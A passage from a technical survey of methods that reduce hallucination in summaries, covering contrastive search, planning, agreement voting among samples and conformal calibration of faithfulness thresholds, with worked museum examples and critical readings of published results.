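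Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search does use the source directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, consider the four most probable tokens at each step and choose the token v with the highest score:

score(v) = (1 − α − β) × p(v | text so far) − α × max sim(v, earlier output tokens) + β × max sim(v, source tokens)

The function sim compares the network's internal representations of two tokens. The second term penalises repetition, and the third rewards similarity to something in the source. They set α and β to 0.3, which leaves a weight of 0.4 on the probability.

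In the museum example, "spring" had a probability of 0.20 and "June" 0.15. Suppose both have a similarity of 0.4 to the earlier output, but "spring" has a similarity of 0.6 to the source and "June" 0.9. "Spring" scores 0.08 − 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.14 and "June" scores 0.06 − 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.21, so the method correctly chooses "June". But "Monday", with a probability of 0.05 and the same similarities as "June", would score 0.17 and also beat "spring". BLooP's bonus for word pairs has the same weakness.

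On CNN/DM articles, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 52.0 on FEQA, a question-answering measure of faithfulness, compared with 40.8 for the same search without the source term. Human voters who compared summaries of 60 articles also favored the new method, giving it over 60% of the votes, more than twice as many as the older search. The score for lack of repetition fell slightly, from 94.2 to 93.2. The FEQA scores should be read with some caution, because beam search also scored far below greedy decoding on FEQA (24.6 against 42.5), whereas Wan and colleagues' raters found beam search more faithful on CNN/DM. Chen, Wu and colleagues also did not compare their method with a generator that copies as much, so part of the gain may come from copying.

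The method has no random step, so rerunning it with the same settings produces the same summary. It can make a single summary more faithful without making it repetitive, but it does not produce a varied set of candidates to filter.

### Planning in later systems

Later work planned summaries with questions instead of entities. Unlike the bare entity "June", a question such as "When will the museum reopen?" specifies a relation as well as a topic. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), Narayan, Maynez and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs as the plan and reported that their models were more factual than models without planning. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) let users change the summary by editing the plan. Its interactive version used questions without answers. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) applied question plans to text that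 cites its sources. To vary the training questions, it generated ten for each sentence of a reference summary and ten more for the whole summary.

Large language models can plan in ordinary prose before they answer, but this does not reliably make summaries more faithful. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared eight prompting strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Writing out the reasoning often brought summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful to the source. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer sometimes lowered factual consistency. Unlike a list of entities, free-form reasoning is hard to prune by matching it against the article, and it gives the model more opportunities to elaborate.

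The idea of sampling a plan has lasted better as a way to increase diversity. In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a few keywords or a short summary of its intended answer, and then the answer itself. They sample the first step at a high temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even, and the second at a lower one. Composition Sampling is similar, but uses beam search for the second step. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to write reader comments on news articles, the comments were more varied at the same level of coherence. However, this does not test for hallucination, because a comment does not have to be faithful to the article.

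Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, found that training often concentrates a newer model's probabilities on a few answers, which makes sampled plans repetitive too. Their method has the model break a task into several decisions, such as the setting and narrator of a story. For each decision, the model lists distinct options, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. Later options depend on earlier choices.

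The measure of variety was the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different responses in a set. It counted only responses that met a quality threshold of about 95% of the average for ordinary sampling. In sets of 128 chat responses from Claude Opus 4.8, the full method scored 10.6. Listing complete plans and picking one at random scored 7.6. Letting the model choose from its own lists scored 5.3, because the model tended to favour options near the middle.

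Geng and colleagues tested open-ended tasks, which have no source to contradict. For a summary, the options could be facts from the article, and a checker could remove unsupported ones before the random choice. This would keep the main advantage of Composition Sampling without relying on the model's own randomness. The loss on XSum suggests this approach would work best for sources with many facts, since a short plan has little variety left after pruning.

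## Choosing the candidate that other samples support

The filters described so far mostly compare a candidate with its source. Other methods compare the candidates with each other, assuming that supported details recur across samples while invented ones vary. If an article gives June as a museum's reopening date, most samples should include that month, and the errors should be spread across other dates, such as July or autumn.

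The idea comes from self-consistency, in which a model works through the same problem several times and the most common final answer is selected. According to *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), this only works if the problem has a single definite answer, such as a number. Two good summaries of an article rarely match word for word, so a vote among summaries needs a looser measure of agreement.

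### Agreement scores in dialogue

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, measured agreement by entailment. (This is a different team from the Wan and colleagues who developed lookahead.) In their task, a model receives a short text and a conversation, and has to reply without going beyond the text. Their method, Certainty-based Response Ranking, generates five replies and returns the one with the highest certainty. One version measures certainty with an agreement score, which adds up the entailment probabilities between a reply sᵢ and all the candidates sⱼ:

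agreement(sᵢ) = Σ entailment(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The other version ignores the other replies and uses the average log probability of the reply's own tokens.

In one example, the text says that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. Ordinary sampling produced "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee", while selecting by agreement score produced "He was born in Mississippi". The table shows the percentage of replies from the smallest GPT-2 model that a classifier judged faithful on three dialogue collections.

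| Candidates | Ranked by | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | No ranking | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Nucleus sampling | Agreement | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |
| Nucleus sampling | Average log probability | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Beam search | No ranking | 66.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
| Beam search | Agreement | 71.6 | 44.8 | 13.2 |
| Beam search | Average log probability | 73.9 | 42.9 | 11.6 |

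Wan, Wu and colleagues tested four models with three decoding methods on these collections, which gives 36 comparisons. Ranking candidates by agreement worked better than not ranking them in 33 of the comparisons. But ranking by the generator's own probability, which needs no entailment classifier, beat ranking by agreement in 23 of the 24 comparisons with randomly sampled candidates. With beam search candidates, agreement beat probability in seven of 12 comparisons and tied in one.

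Agreement between samples helped little on TopicalChat, where only about one reply in seven was faithful to begin with. When most samples are unfaithful, choosing the one that the others support can't be expected to work unless their errors differ.

### Two votes among five candidates

Suppose a generator writes the five sentences below about the museum that will reopen in June. Each row gives invented probabilities that each of the other sentences entails the one in that row, followed by their sum.

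| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The museum reopens in June. | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.97 |
| B. The museum will open again in June. | 0.96 | – | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| C. The museum reopens on 1 June. | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| D. The museum reopens in July. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| E. The museum reopens in autumn. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 0.08 |

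Sentence A wins, although the calculation never used the article. C loses because A and B do not entail its invented day.

The direction of entailment affects which candidate is chosen. If the score measured how strongly each sentence entails the others, C would score highest, with 1.95 against 1.10 for A, because a sentence with an extra detail still entails the plainer versions. Wan, Wu and colleagues describe their score as the probability that two replies entail each other, which leaves the direction unclear. Counting support from the other sentences is safer, but it favours the least specific candidate, as with the reply about Presley, which was correct but left out the town.

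Now suppose the generator has learned from many similar articles that closed museums reopen in spring. Three of its five samples say spring and two say June. With similar probabilities, each "spring" sentence scores about 1.96 and each "June" sentence about 1.02, so the method chooses a "spring" sentence, which is wrong. Comparing the sentences with the article could have caught the mistake.

Voting among more samples helps when the correct answer is more common than any single mistake, but makes the result worse when one mistake is more common. If 60% of samples are wrong and all make the same mistake, that mistake wins a majority vote 68% of the time with five samples and 85% of the time with 25. If only 30% are wrong, it wins 16% of the time with five samples and 2% with 25. If the 60% were instead spread evenly over six wrong months, June, the correct month, would usually get the most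 votes among 25 samples, because each wrong month would appear in only about 10% of them.

### Sample and Select

Long summaries rarely agree on everything, so Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, hold a separate vote on each sentence. Their method is called Sample and Select:

1. The model writes five versions of the next sentence by nucleus sampling, with p = 0.9.
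2. Each version gets a score for how many of the five contain each of its words, averaged over its words. A version without a subject and a verb gets zero.
3. The version with the highest score joins the summary, and the model writes the next sentence from there.
4. The summary ends once any of the five samples has ended.

Suppose two of five samples are "The museum reopens in June", and the other three are "The museum reopens in July", "The museum reopens in autumn" and "The museum reopens in June after roof repairs". The first four words occur in all five samples and "June" in three, so the short June sentence scores (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 5 = 4.6. The July and autumn sentences each score 4.2. The longest sentence scores only 26 / 8 = 3.25, because its last three words appear in no other sample. The top-scoring sentence gives the right month, but the most informative correct sentence ranks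 below both wrong ones.

Malon and Zhu tested the method on 175 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with scores out of 100. DoLa adjusts token probabilities by comparing the model's early and late layers. SelfCheckGPT was designed to detect hallucinations by comparing a text with other samples, and Malon and Zhu adapted it to choose sentences.

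| Method | Entailment, CNN/DM | Entailment, XSum | Question answering, CNN/DM | Question answering, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.7 | 35.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 44.8 | 37.8 | 59.9 | 57.2 |
| Beam search | 47.4 | 38.6 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| DoLa | 43.6 | 33.9 | 58.6 | 56.0 |
| Whole summaries, by average log probability | 46.4 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Whole summaries, by agreement score | 45.3 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
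| Sentences, by SelfCheckGPT | 55.0 | 42.5 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Sample and Select | 61.9 | 52.2 | 64.2 | 60.0 |

The agreement score from Certainty-based Response Ranking did about as well as plain nucleus sampling here. One probable reason is that a single differing detail stops one long summary from entailing another. Rewriting from the chosen sentence also improved entailment. The full method scored 61.9 on CNN/DM, compared with 51.0 when the model wrote five complete summaries first and the method then picked sentences from them.

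Sample and Select's advantage over beam search depends on the measure. It scored about 14 points higher by entailment on both collections, but by question answering it scored half a point higher on CNN/DM and lower on XSum. With the Mistral model, it scored five to six points higher than beam search by entailment and five to six points lower by question answering.

Crowdworkers also checked each sentence of Llama's summaries of 50 articles. On CNN/DM, they found no error in 74.7% of sentences from Sample and Select and 69.0% from beam search. On XSum, the shares were 74.1% for Sample and Select and 73.9% for beam search. But the errors behind these figures include an opening "Sure!". If only contradicted and unsupported sentences count, the error rate on CNN/DM is 8.1% for Sample and Select and 12.6% for beam search, while on XSum it is 8.6% and 8.5%. Sample and Select therefore seems to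 have reduced hallucination on CNN/DM but not on XSum, where summaries are more abstractive.

### Similarity ordering during training

Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, use agreement to train a summariser instead of to choose its output. After training, the model writes summaries with ordinary decoding and needs no vote. They started from BRIO, an earlier method that trains a model to give higher probability to candidates that resemble the human reference. References often contain unsupported details, so BRIDO also rewards candidates that resemble each other:

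score(Sᵢ) = [Σ R(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) + α × R(Sᵢ, reference)] / (N − 1 + α)

R is the ROUGE overlap between two summaries, the sum covers the other N − 1 candidates, and α is the weight of the reference. For each pair in which Sᵢ scores higher than Sⱼ, the training loss includes

max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + margin)

where f is the model's log probability for the summary, adjusted for length. The model pays a penalty unless it rates the higher-scoring candidate as more probable by at least the margin.

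The paper's abstract reports improvements of 6.25% on XSum and 3.82% on CNN/DM. These are relative gains over BRIO in GPT-4's consistency ratings, which rose from 3.68 to 3.91 out of 5 on XSum and from 4.45 to 4.62 on CNN/DM. The percentages do not measure how many fewer summaries contained hallucinations.

Mutual similarity also accounts for only part of the gain. The best version used 32 candidates and α = 31, so the reference counted as much as all the other candidates together. When Lee, Goka and Ko ranked candidates by the reference alone but kept their other settings, the ratings were 3.77 and 4.52, so about 40% of the gain on each collection came from those other settings. With no weight on the reference, the ratings were 3.89 and 4.58, so mutual similarity alone did nearly as well as the best version.

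A question-answering measure gave a less favourable result on CNN/DM, where the original BART model scored 80.6, the best-rated BRIDO 70.6 and BRIO 65.9. Lee, Goka and Ko attribute BART's lead to copying, which is plausible, but they had no human ratings to check this. They also chose their settings using the same GPT-4 ratings that they reported.

### Varied samples and a typical winner

The samples must vary, because an invention that appears in every candidate looks like a fact. Lee, Goka and Ko therefore used a form of beam search that penalizes similar candidates. The XSum rating was 3.80 with a penalty of 0.1, 3.89 with 0.3 and 3.86 with 1.0. They expected too large a penalty to produce poor candidates, but the differences between these ratings are small.

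After generating varied candidates, the method returns the most typical one. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the largest cluster and return the output nearest its centre. On maths problems, this beat random choice by up to 17 points, while choosing the output farthest from the overall centre lost nearly 20. On CNN/DM summaries, the gain was only about one point of ROUGE-1, which does not measure faithfulness.

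Maths problems have one right answer, so unusual answers are usually wrong, but an unusual summary may just mention a true detail that the others left out. An agreement score cannot distinguish such a detail from an invented one. Agreement is also a poor way to prune a pool that should stay varied. In the museum example, the two highest-scoring sentences, A and B, say the same thing. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) merges the segments on which several samples agree instead of picking one sample. This could retain more content, but a detail that occurs only once could still be lost.

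Soetedjo and colleagues separate the candidates from the voters. They generate 16 candidates and compare each with 64 other samples, which never become the output themselves. The voters can then be varied without lowering the quality of the candidates, although this takes 1,024 comparisons per article. They combine the average agreement with a score against the source:

total = w × Z(agreement) + (1 − w) × Z(source score)

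Z puts both scores on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The value of w is 0.75. The table adds agreement to the earlier comparison of CNN/DM summaries from three older summarisers, again with FENICE as the source score and FIZZ as the test.

| Selected by | Random samples | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| Source score only | 55.8 | 68.9 |
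| 75% agreement, 25% source score | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Agreement only | 47.3 | 60.6 |

Agreement improved the random samples but made the beam search candidates worse. This comparison is biased towards the source score, because FENICE and FIZZ work in similar ways. Agreement did better on a measure of whether the human reference and the summary entail each other, but Soetedjo and colleagues used the same measure for their votes. In the human ratings mentioned earlier, combining the two scores did slightly better than ordinary decoding, but agreement alone did not. On this evidence, agreement is more useful as an addition to a source check than as a replacement.

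### A different kind of self-consistency

Yuan and Zhang's December 2025 study of reasoning in summarisation includes a method called self-consistency, which is best-of-N selection by a language model judge. GPT-4.1 writes three summaries, and the judge scores each against the document, with faithfulness and coverage worth 35% each and coherence and concision 15% each. The method selects the highest-scoring summary and does not measure whether the three agree.

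Its results for faithfulness are mixed. Without worked examples in the prompt, the selected summaries averaged 60.0 on AlignScore, compared with 72.2 for a single summary from a plain prompt. One of the eight collections, with scores of 6.4 and 83.5, accounts for about four fifths of that gap. So large a difference is hard to believe, because the three candidates came from the same plain prompt. With two worked examples, the selected summaries averaged 58.2 and the plain ones 57.6. Two human raters gave the selected summaries 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness and the plain ones 4.22. The study therefore gives no good reason to think this kind of selection helps or harms faithfulness.

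### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch by voting.

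Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that measures how much the answers vary in meaning between samples. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some scores below 0.5 are to be expected, because a mistake repeated 16 times looks more reliable to the detector than a correct answer with some variation.

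These questions came without a source. An article that states the right answer should prevent some of the errors, but it does not prevent all of them. *AdvSumm* (2025) studies summarisers that associate names with nationalities and can give a person a nationality that the article does not support. If a model does this in every sample, the samples will all agree on the wrong nationality.

Using different models as voters may help. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

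The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things, because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly and required it to repeat the error in every sample, while the law study included only models that had failed. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so models that err are more likely to agree. Still, the law result shows that different models can share enough mistakes to make a vote less accurate than the best single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. A check against the source can detect them if the checker does not make the same mistake.

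## Conformal thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Many of the thresholds so far were conventions or defaults, such as the 0.5 that Godbole and Jia used and the 0.99 in Parrot's example. Neither is an error rate. One checker may give most faithful sentences 0.95 and another 0.6, so the same threshold can be lax for the first and strict for the second. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose settings with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee is narrower than it may seem.

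### Thresholds set by hand

Commercial filters usually let the customer choose the threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a filter that gives each response two scores. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the grounding score measures how well the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures how well the response answers the user's question. The customer sets a minimum for each, between 0 and 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7, the filter blocks a response that scores 0.9 for grounding and 0.6 for relevance. Customers can also have the filter report low scores without blocking anything, which is a sensible way to test a threshold.

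The relevance score catches some responses that a faithfulness filter would pass. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. However, long responses pass the relevance check more easily, because one relevant chunk makes the whole response count as relevant.

AWS suggests a high threshold for applications such as customer-facing finance, where mistakes matter more. For conversational uses, its guide recommends starting at 0.7 with the newer of the checker's two versions. The older version lowers the score even for reasonable inferences, so the same response can score differently in each. AWS therefore advises customers who switch versions to test their thresholds on their own data, and this is sensible with any checker.

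Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec* uses a threshold to decide which facts to cite in support of a claim, rather than to block output. The default is 0.6, and a higher setting gives fewer but stronger citations.

### Thresholds chosen from labelled answers

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the way banks manage the risks of their statistical models. The people responsible for an application first decide how many errors they can tolerate, and the developers turn that into a confidence level. The developers then collect human-labelled answers, choose a threshold on one part of the data and check it on the rest.

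Sarmah and colleagues tested this on 7,703 answers from HaluBench, a set of questions, source passages and answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or not. Three open-source checkers, all using GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. The simplest method, which took the average score plus or minus a margin, failed. They attribute the failure to the scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve. But the formula would have been unsuitable even for scores that followed a bell curve, because it only estimates the average. With this many answers and a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin is less than 0.01, and such a narrow band around the average does not separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones.

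A more useful method finds the threshold that still passes a chosen share of the faithful answers:

| Share of faithful answers to keep | RAGAS | DeepEval | UpTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three checkers need a threshold of 0 to keep 97.5% of the faithful answers, but that threshold also keeps every hallucinated answer. Evidently a few per cent of the faithful answers scored 0 or close to it.

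The table also gives a cautious user a less strict threshold. In Sarmah and colleagues' example, an organisation that accepts 5% hallucinations asks for 95% confidence. With this method, a higher confidence level lowers the threshold, because it protects faithful answers from rejection and does not limit how many hallucinated ones pass. Sarmah and colleagues also describe setting the threshold so that only 5% of hallucinated answers pass, which is much closer to what the organisation wants.

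The conformal version labels each answer "faithful", "hallucinated" or both, so that the correct label is included at a chosen rate, or confidence level. With UpTrain's scores, 15% of answers got both labels at the 80% level and 63% did at the 90% level, meaning the checker could not classify them at that level. This is less convenient than a single threshold, but it shows more clearly how poorly the scores separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones.

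### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a model reads articles about closed museums and gives each of the twelve months a probability of being the reopening date. A developer has 99 articles with known dates and wants the set to contain the correct month at least 90% of the time:

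1. For each article, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct month. High values mean that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.93.
3. For a new article, include every month whose value is 0.93 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.07.

If the model gives June 0.60, July 0.25, September 0.08 and every other month less than 0.07, the set is June, July and September. The guarantee holds because the new article is like the other 99, so its value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The chance that it ranks 90th or lower is therefore at least 90%. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a worse model produces larger sets.

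Standard conformal prediction needs a list of all possible answers, which is easy to write if the answer is a month but impossible if it is a summary. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues therefore build a set of candidate answers by sampling, and use labelled examples to decide when to stop sampling.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

The number of samples needed depends on the input. If each sample had an independent probability p of being acceptable, the smallest number that gives at most a probability ε of having no acceptable sample would be

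k = log ε / log(1 − p), rounded up

With ε = 0.1, that is one sample when p is 0.9, seven when p is 0.3 and 22 when p is 0.1. In practice nobody knows p for a new input, and it varies from one input to the next. Quach and colleagues use the scores of the samples themselves as a rough guide, with three adjustable settings:

1. Draw a candidate from the generator.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below λ₂. The score is the generator's own probability for the text, adjusted for length.
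3. Reject it if its similarity to any candidate already in the set is above λ₁. The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's confidence score is at least λ₃.
5. Repeat until the set passes or the limit of 20 samples is reached.

The confidence score can be the highest quality score in the set or the sum of all the quality scores. The following example applies the procedure to the museum that will reopen in June, using invented scores and the sum. The settings are λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 1.

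| Draw | Candidate | Quality | Highest similarity | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The museum will reopen in July. | 0.40 | – | Kept | 0.40 |
| 2 | The museum will reopen in June. | 0.38 | 0.83 | Too similar | 0.40 |
| 3 | Storm damage has closed the gallery. | 0.05 | – | Low quality | 0.40 |
| 4 | Visitors can return in June after roof repairs. | 0.35 | 0.14 | Kept | 0.75 |
| 5 | The museum is shut until June for roof work. | 0.30 | 0.27 | Kept, then stop | 1.05 |

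The procedure draws five candidates and keeps three. The second draw is correct, but the procedure rejects it as a near-duplicate because it shares five of its six words with the wrong sentence. Removing candidates with similar wording keeps the set small, but it can discard a correct version that differs from a mistake by one word. The wrong sentence also contributes 0.40 towards stopping.

### The guarantee and its two error levels

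The three settings have to be chosen so that the final set usually contains an acceptable candidate. Quach and colleagues prove that their procedure satisfies

P( P(the set contains at least one acceptable candidate) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new inputs, and the outer one is over the labelled examples used for calibration. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead to settings that fail on no more than 20% of new inputs. The remaining calibration sets make poor settings look good by chance.

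To calibrate, they run the procedure with many combinations of settings on the labelled inputs and count the failures, meaning the inputs whose set contains nothing acceptable. For each combination, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε:

p-value = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures)

A small p-value is good evidence that the true rate is below ε. Suppose there are 100 labelled inputs, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. The failure counts and set sizes below are invented:

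| Settings | Failures in 100 | p-value | Average set size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.001 | 6.1 | Valid |
| B | 11 | 0.013 | 4.4 | Valid |
| C | 13 | 0.047 | 3.2 | Valid |
| D | 15 | 0.129 | 2.7 | Not valid, so stop |
| E | 12 | – | 2.5 | Not tested |

Of the settings that passed, C produces the smallest sets, so it would be a natural choice. Settings D failed on 15% of inputs, below the 20% limit, but 100 examples are too few to rule out a true rate above 20%. With 2,000 examples, up to about 370 failures (18.5%) would be acceptable.

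Settings E had few enough failures to pass, but the procedure must not test them after D has failed. If a developer ran independent tests on 20 bad combinations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this. A bad combination can then pass only if the first bad one in the sequence does, which has a probability of at most δ. The order has to come from data not used for the tests. Quach and colleagues used one part of their examples to find promising combinations, sorted from most to least likely to pass, and another part to test them.

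Any combination that passes carries the guarantee, so they pick the one with the lowest average cost on the calibration data:

cost = 0.5 × set size + 0.5 × share of samples drawn after the first acceptable one

If a run draws eight samples, the third is the first acceptable one, and the final set holds four, the penalty is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5/8, or about 2.3. The second term is always less than 0.5, so set size matters most.

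The procedure returns no result when no settings meet the target failure rate. For example, if 15% of inputs have no acceptable candidate among 20 samples, no settings can bring the failure rate below 15%.

### What the sets contained

Quach and colleagues tested three tasks, each with its own definition of "acceptable":

| Task | Generator | A candidate is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B, without a source text | It exactly matches a reference answer |
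| CNN/DM news summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.35 |
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 | A classifier assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |

In 100 random trials per task, the average failure rate stayed at or below the chosen limit. Averaged over the error levels tested, the calibrated sets for the trivia questions were less than half the size of sets made by drawing a fixed number of samples for every question. For the two tasks with longer outputs, both methods gave sets of similar size. Stopping when the single best candidate scored high enough generally wasted the fewest samples.

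The examples they print, which used the sum of quality scores, give an idea of the sets:

| Input | Samples drawn | Kept | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: boat debris found off Oregon | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| News: an injured footballer's dance video | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| News: hormone therapy for prostate cancer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| News: a report on cycling's governing body | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X-ray with scarring | 3 | 3 | 1 |
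| X-ray with an enlarged heart | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For the news summaries, calibration set λ₂ to minus infinity, so the procedure rejected summaries only for similarity, not for low quality. This makes sense given how poorly the quality score separated good summaries from bad ones. In the hormone therapy set, the acceptable summary scored 0.51 and the unacceptable one 0.91.

The similarity limit of 0.87 let through summaries that hardly differ, so a large set can still offer little choice. For example, two of the eight summaries about the boat debris describe a section of boat from the 2011 Japanese tsunami found off the Oregon coast, then give the same sentence about a small environmental threat.

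These examples illustrate the algorithm better than they record it. In the boat set, the printed scores add up to 1.07 by the seventh sample, above the stated λ₃ of 1.02, yet sampling continued to the nineteenth, so either the scores or the threshold must be wrong. The error level is also unclear, because the settings list ε as 0.7, which would allow 70% of sets to fail, while one caption gives the limit as 30%.

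### Marking the sentences that are probably right

A set with one good summary in eight still leaves the reader to find it. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second step that splits every candidate into sentences, scores each and marks those that score at least γ. It comes with its own guarantee:

P( P(every marked sentence is correct) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

This is strict in that a single wrong sentence makes the whole input count as a failure. Calibration searches for the setting that marks the most sentences within that limit. It also runs on all 20 samples, including those the first step would have rejected, so that the guarantee holds for any smaller set. The two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

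For the news summaries, an entailment classifier found more correct sentences than the generator's probabilities did. In the boat example, the step marked only sentences with the main fact, that debris off Oregon might come from the tsunami, and left out the details that varied between samples. In the hormone therapy example, it marked nothing. An input with no marked sentences counts as a success, so a low error rate doesn't mean the step was useful.

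### What the guarantee leaves out

The first guarantee is only that a set contains at least one acceptable output, so it is a much weaker way of pruning hallucinations than it sounds. The boat set counted as a success even though all but one of its summaries were unacceptable.

The definition of "acceptable" matters even more. For the news summaries, it meant sharing enough words with the human reference, and nobody compared the candidates with the article. If the reference is "The museum will reopen in June", then "The museum will reopen in July" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.83 and passes easily. The opposite mistake also occurs, as when several boat summaries were rejected over small differences in wording, although they make the same two points as the one acceptable summary. For one X-ray, a report that put the scarring in the wrong lung counted as acceptable because the 14 labels do not distinguish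 left from right.

Quach and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prove that the guarantee still holds for the real standard if calibration uses a stricter one, which accepts only good candidates but may miss some. Word overlap isn't stricter in this sense, since it also accepts bad candidates. For a faithfulness filter, the best labels would come from people comparing each candidate with its source, but this is expensive because calibration needs labels for up to 20 candidates per input.

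The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Suppose 80% of articles are short and 20% are long, and the procedure fails on 5% of the short ones and 75% of the long ones. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 75% = 19%, which satisfies a limit of 20% even though the procedure fails on most long articles. A developer who needs the limit to hold for long articles can calibrate on them separately.

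Finally, the new inputs must come from the same source as the calibration data. A threshold calibrated on news may fail on hospital notes, and even on news if the topics change. The proof also doesn't cover conversations, because each prompt depends on the ones before it.

### Conditioning the output instead of editing it

Other conformal methods return a single response and delete its doubtful claims. A method that Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024 splits a response into claims, scores each and removes those below a calibrated threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such editing after generation, especially Mohri and Hashimoto's method.

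Deletion works badly when claims depend on each other. Suppose a response reads, "The roof repairs will cost £2 million. The council will pay half of that." If the filter removes the first sentence, the second no longer makes sense. The problem is worse when the filter removes a step from a mathematical solution. Asking a model to rewrite the remaining claims can introduce new errors. Deletion also cannot replace a poor response with a better one that the same model might have written.

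Emmenegger and colleagues instead keep or reject each response as a whole, which is the kind of threshold filter described at the start, with two additions. They calibrate the threshold τ, and they allow the system to decline. The score of a response is the product of its claims' scores:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Each s is GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the claim is correct if all earlier ones are. If these estimates were perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 on their product would ensure that at least 90% of the responses that pass contain no false claim. Like other strict filters, this one passes short responses more easily, since ten claims at 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60.

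The system adds a refusal such as "I don't know" to the possible outputs, with a starting probability β of 0.1 and a score of 1, so the refusal always passes. After filtering, the system rescales the probabilities of the surviving responses and the refusal to sum to one. If 10 of 20 sampled responses pass, the refusal's probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. If two pass, it is 53%, and if none pass, the system always declines to answer. Statisticians call this posterior sampling, which here means drawing from the model's distribution conditioned on a high score.

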